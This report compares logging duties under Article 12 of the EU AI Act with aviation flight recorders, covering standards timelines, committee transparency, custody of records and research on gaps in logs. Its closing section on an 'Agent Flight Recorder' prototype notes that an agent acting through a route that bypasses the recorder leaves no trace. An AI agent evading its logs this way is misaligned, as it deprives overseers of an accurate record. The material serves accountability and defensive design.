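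Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached the final-draft stage by early June. At that stage, national bodies normally approve or reject the text without changing its substance. A catalogue entry still listed the standard as a final draft on 5 December.

The European draft is further behind. On 28 May 2026, CEN sent it to national standards bodies for comment, a stage called enquiry. The original due date was 12 February 2025. CEN plans to publish the finished standard on 30 May 2027. That standard depends on the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN plans to publish two weeks later, on 14 June 2027.

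The logging duties apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, so the plan leaves about six months. The Commission must also review the standard before citing it. For EN 18286, eleven weeks passed between the announcement and the citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard in mid-August 2027, and providers would have about three and a half months to adapt. The draft reached enquiry more than fifteen months late, so a further delay of that length would not be surprising.

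### What applies if the standard is late?

Article 12 will apply even if the standards are not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date depend partly on their readiness, but the amendment of July 2026 set fixed dates. If there is no harmonised standard to follow, a provider must show by its own reasoning that its system can record the relevant events.

A provider could use ISO/IEC 24970 or the European draft as a guide, and a sensible one probably would. Neither would give it a presumption of conformity, and the European draft carries a warning that it may change without notice. A provider that builds its logging around the May 2026 text may have to rebuild part of it.

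Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead if the standards bodies fail to deliver on time and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable period. These also give a presumption of conformity, but they are less voluntary than a standard because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

A delay would be worst for providers of biometric systems. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available, these providers must have an independent body assess their systems instead of doing it themselves. The provider of a CV-screening tool would face more uncertainty but would follow the same assessment procedure.

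### Who writes the standards?

A private committee is writing these drafts, which will influence how long evidence of discrimination or injury survives. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, set up the committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that the committee discloses neither its members' affiliations nor its minutes, and that large technology companies dominate it.

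The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after citation. But the Commission said it may not interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements and the procedure was lawful. The committee therefore largely decides matters such as whether irreversibility is the test for longer retention.

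The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely accepted this account of the Commission's oversight. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and described the Commission's review of standards as meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Neither the Commission nor the standards bodies appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

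The law on access is clearer for finished standards than for drafts. Anjinho noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing approved harmonised standards. The court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Those papers could show, for example, who argued for or against a longer retention period.

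*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Legislators could use it to require the openness that the Ombudsman can only recommend, but probably not before the committee finishes the logging standard.

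## How far does the comparison with flight recorders hold?

The comparison between AI logs and flight recorders is older than the AI Act, and its early supporters wanted different things from it. In February 2017, the European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the machine's decisions. Parliament wanted transparency, and thought it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life.

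Parliament used "black box" to mean a recorder. In AI research, the term more often describes a model whose inner workings people cannot follow, which is the problem Parliament hoped a recorder would ease.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, took aviation as their model more directly. They proposed that robots and autonomous systems continuously record sensor readings and internal status data, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. They also wanted the recorder to help establish accountability and responsibility. By 2021, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2*, Winfield was describing the proposal as one for "all robots (and AIs)" and also comparing the device with event recorders in cars. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*.

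Lawyers considering how to compensate victims reached a similar idea. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote for the European Commission, recommended "logging by design", though its key findings do not mention aircraft. Producers would have to build in recording if the information was typically essential for establishing whether a risk had materialised and logging was proportionate to its cost and its effect on other people's rights. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have proved, unless the defendant showed otherwise. An operator who had to pay as a result could recover the money from the producer who left the logging out.

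Much of the writing that compares Article 12 to a flight recorder comes from practitioners and vendors. *Article 12 — The Black Box Requirement*, which promotes its own record-keeping protocol, says that the article requires a record of what a human did with each recommendation and that tamper evidence is mandatory. Article 12 does not expressly require either for a CV-screening tool. Both may be good advice, but the claim that Article 12 requires them is not settled legal opinion.

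### How aviation uses its recorders

Aircraft carry two main kinds of recorder, one for flight data and one for sound in the cockpit. EU Regulation 965/2012 contains the operating rules for commercial flights, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. In that version, the UK CAA's *CAT.IDE.A.190 Flight data recorder* covers, among others, turbine-powered aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 5,700 kg. The basic parameters to record are time, altitude, airspeed, normal acceleration and heading, and many aeroplanes must record more.

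A recorder keeps only the most recent hours and overwrites the rest. The older durations in the UK CAA's *CAT.IDE.A.185 Cockpit voice recorder* were 30 minutes or two hours, so a crew could easily lose the recording of a serious incident after landing safely. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that many aeroplanes must now keep at least 25 hours. The United States is following with a 25-hour rule that newly built aircraft must meet from 2027 and the existing fleet by 2030, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *FAA Adopts 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Requirement for New Aircraft* (2026).

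The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the worldwide standards in annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. These standards are not strictly binding, but states must notify ICAO if they depart from them (De Courville, Foreman and Girault, *Scenario-based study of legal aspects*, 2022). Annex 6 lists the recorders that must be able to survive a crash. Since 2021 it has also required large new aircraft types to have a means of recovering the data promptly. This change followed the loss of Air France flight 447 and Malaysia Airlines flight 370.

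The airline loses control of the recorder after an accident. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires each member state to have a permanent investigation authority that is independent of the bodies that certify aircraft and license pilots. The authority must investigate every accident and serious incident, except some minor ones involving light or unmanned aircraft. The lead investigator gets immediate access to the recorders and control over them, and keeps custody even if a judicial inquiry begins.

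Everyone involved must take steps to prevent recordings from being erased after the flight. The UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings* requires the operator to preserve them for 60 days unless the investigating authority directs otherwise. The authority publishes its report within 12 months if possible. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply, stating what action they are taking or considering, or why they are taking none.

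The investigation may not apportion blame or liability, and the report must protect the anonymity of the people involved. ICAO's Annex 13 and the EU regulation both restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings for other purposes, though the EU regulation allows somewhat wider use of flight data, including for maintenance. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/2338* accepts that airlines may also use voice recordings to maintain or improve safety, but the operating rules require the prior consent of the crew and maintenance staff concerned.

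A court or other competent authority may still order disclosure of protected material if the benefits outweigh the harm to the current and future investigations. A prosecutor may also run an inquiry into who was to blame, separate from the safety investigation into causes.

### The two regimes compared

| | Flight recorders | Logs under the AI Act | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Prescribed parameters and cockpit sound | Events relevant to three purposes, which the provider selects; a fixed minimum only for remote biometric identification | Weakens the comparison, because investigators cannot count on finding a particular entry |
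| Duration | The latest 25 hours on many aeroplanes | At least six months | Reflects a different purpose: a crash is obvious at once, but bias may take months to appear |
| Protection against loss | Recorders that can survive a crash | No specific rule in the logging articles | Mostly reflects a different purpose, because few AI failures destroy the server |
| Protection against tampering | Investigators take control of the recorder after an accident | No specific rule in the logging articles | Weakens the comparison, because a company under suspicion may hold the only copy |
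| Custody | The lead investigator, after an accident | The provider or deployer, even after an incident | Weakens the comparison |
| Who investigates | An independent state authority | The provider first, reporting to a market surveillance authority | Weakens the comparison |
| Permitted use | Mainly safety, with disclosure to courts as an exception | Monitoring, enforcement and compensation claims | Reflects a different purpose, but may discourage thorough logging |

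The most important differences are in who holds the records and who investigates. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer leads the inquiry into an aeroplane crash, but after a serious AI incident the provider investigates its own product, using logs whose contents it chose and which it may store itself.

Some of the difference in content is unavoidable. All aeroplanes have an altitude and an airspeed, but a CV-screening tool and an insulin controller share hardly any measurements. The Act could still set a fixed list of items to log for each type of system, as it does with the four items for remote biometric identification.

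The rules on permitted use are harder to judge. A rejected applicant may need the log to prove discrimination, so a rule that reserved logs for safety research would prevent one of their main uses. But a provider that expects an authority or a claimant to read its log has a reason to record less. According to de Courville and colleagues, ICAO's Annex 19, on aviation safety management, treats protecting safety data as essential to keeping it available. The AI Act relies instead on the threat of fines for recording too little, which works only if an authority can tell when a log leaves out too much.

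### Does the record explain the event?

Investigators need more than a flight recorder to explain an accident. In the EU, they may also examine the wreckage, question witnesses, order tests on the people who operated the aircraft and inspect the manufacturer's records. They can use physics to work out what an aeroplane did from its speed and acceleration, but there is no comparable way to work out why a language model gave a CV a low score.

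AI logs do have one advantage over flight recorders, because an investigator may be able to rerun the software but cannot repeat the accident flight. If the employer kept the two-column CV and the provider kept the exact version of the tool, the investigator could submit the CV in its original layout and again in a single column, then compare the scores. This works best if the same input always produces the same output. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that conventional machine-learning models can usually meet this condition, but that systems built on large language models often do not, because they generate text partly at random.

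Four papers from 2026 identify further things that a log may fail to show.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, errors and model versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to decide or check. It proposes also recording when authority passes between human and machine, when someone exercises oversight, how the two correct misunderstandings and who is responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline chatbot that misinformed a customer, so it has not shown that the extra records improve investigations.

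Aviation supports the general point, because its recorders capture people as well as machines. Cockpit sound can reveal that a pilot misunderstood a warning when the flight data shows only that the aeroplane kept descending. Annex 6 also requires a recorder for the crew's interactions with cockpit displays and instruments on aircraft types submitted for certification since 2023. The equivalent for a CV-screening tool would be a record of whether the recruiter opened the applicant's CV, and for how long, before rejecting her. Keeping such a record would also mean monitoring the recruiter closely, and the AI Act has no counterpart to the consent rule for cockpit sound.

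*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a log can answer a yes-or-no legal question, such as whether a legal condition was met, only if it contains both labels that connect events to the legal category and the relation between events on which the answer depends. In one of its examples, a company has two AI agents. One may read confidential documents about a deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. A plain log shows that both agents acted within their permissions, but it can't show whether information from the documents reached the traders, because it doesn't record where the content of the messages came from.

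The argument is sound but close to true by definition, since the paper assumes a plain log that lacks the necessary information. It matters in practice only if real logs lack it too. The paper proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would use a plain log, the second a log that also traces where information came from, and the third a log with both the tracing and the legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about such relations, the theory would fail. The paper reports no results yet. It also excludes fairness and discrimination, which depend on patterns across many decisions, so it would not settle the rejected applicant's main complaint.

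Mahale examined the problem of identifying which step caused a result, using a simple artificial chain of four steps. The first and third steps have no effect on the outcome. The second retrieves a piece of information, and the fourth follows it 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The retrieval and the final action each determine half of the outcome, which ranges from 0 to 1.

One way to measure a step's influence is to rerun it and all the later steps, and see how much the outcome changes on average. In Mahale's worked example, the original outcome was 1, and rerunning from the retrieval step lowers the average to 0.5. Rerunning from the irrelevant first step also gives 0.5, because the retrieval is rerun too, so the method cannot distinguish that step from the decisive retrieval.

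Mahale's alternative is to redo one step while giving the later steps the same random draws as in the original run. The irrelevant steps then correctly show no effect, but on about one run in ten the retrieval also shows no effect, because its direct influence and its influence through the final action cancel out. To recognise those cases, an investigator would need a record of the original random draws, which few people would think to log.

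Even with a complete record, investigators would still have to decide which question to ask. Mahale compared this second method with an existing rule for finding the point at which the outcome became fixed, and got different steps on 52 of 60 runs. These results come from an artificial chain, and Mahale has not tested how often the problem arises in deployed systems.

The AI Act has no specific terms for systems in which one AI agent divides a task and delegates parts of it to others. Solozobov argues that no single log in such a system shows how the agents reached a decision together, because each agent keeps its own records, often with no shared identifier or coordinated clock. A flight data recorder, by contrast, puts its measurements on one timeline.

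Solozobov rated four types of system on whether they automatically produce six kinds of evidence about a decision. Systems with fixed rules produced five, systems that combine rules with machine learning produced three, machine learning with human review produced one, and multi-agent systems produced none. The ratings are Solozobov's own judgements, not test results, and they cover systems without additional logging. Solozobov expects multi-agent systems to produce partial evidence of four of the six kinds if they add shared identifiers and records of each delegation, and if outside suppliers' agents cooperate.

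### Does Article 12 promise an explanation?

A provider could reply that these papers set a higher standard than the law does. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, not proof of causes, and other articles cover oversight and explanations. On this view, a log is adequate if it shows that something may have gone wrong and helps people find where to look.

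This is a good answer to Mahale's problem. A provider can learn from its logs that a tool ranks two-column CVs too low, then test the tool to find the faulty step, without having stored every random draw. The argument is also a fair answer to the demand for legal labels, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* itself accepts that Article 12 does not prescribe them.

The reply is weaker against the argument about people. Article 12 covers events relevant to identifying risks to fundamental rights, and one such risk is that recruiters approve every ranking without reading it. A log that omits their actions could not show this. The ICML paper's full list of records still goes beyond the text, and a system cannot automatically log a decision that two managers make in conversation. But a provider would struggle to justify a log with no trace of human review.

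The provider of a multi-agent system does not have to explain how each agent reasoned. But if nobody can match one agent's log to another's, the system as a whole is probably not traceable in any useful sense.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Tampering is the easiest of these weaknesses to address with existing technology. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype for AI agents that use software tools. For each action, the prototype records what the agent proposed, which safety checks ran, whether a human approved, what the actual command was and what changed as a result. It also records the sources the agent used, the software version and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because that varies between models and may be confidential.

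Each entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The system also combines the hashes of every 100 entries into one and publishes it on a public blockchain. A company therefore cannot replace its whole log without detection, and an outsider who receives the relevant entries can check them without trusting the company.

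Protecting logs takes too little time, storage and money to justify leaving them unprotected. In tests with 10,000 simulated actions, recording a protected entry typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. A CV-screening tool that logged ten events for each of 240 applicants would need about 1.2 megabytes, not counting the CVs. Publishing the fingerprints on a low-cost blockchain network would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

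The prototype detected every simulated attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to present a second version of the log, with no false alarms. Chained fingerprints alone missed changes to the final entry, because detecting them requires a later entry. The only data from a real agent were 38 actions from five coding tasks, which Bindschaedler and colleagues used to check the prototype's speed. They wrote the simulated incidents and the questions for investigators themselves, so the tests provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a real inquiry.

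The prototype cannot guarantee a complete record. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log will be intact but will not include the action. The prototype also cannot guarantee the accuracy of entries made after an attacker has taken over the computer. Flight recordings can also be incomplete, because a recorder can stop working unnoticed, and aviation rules require operators to check recordings regularly. Article 12 contains no comparable duty to check that the log still captures what it should.
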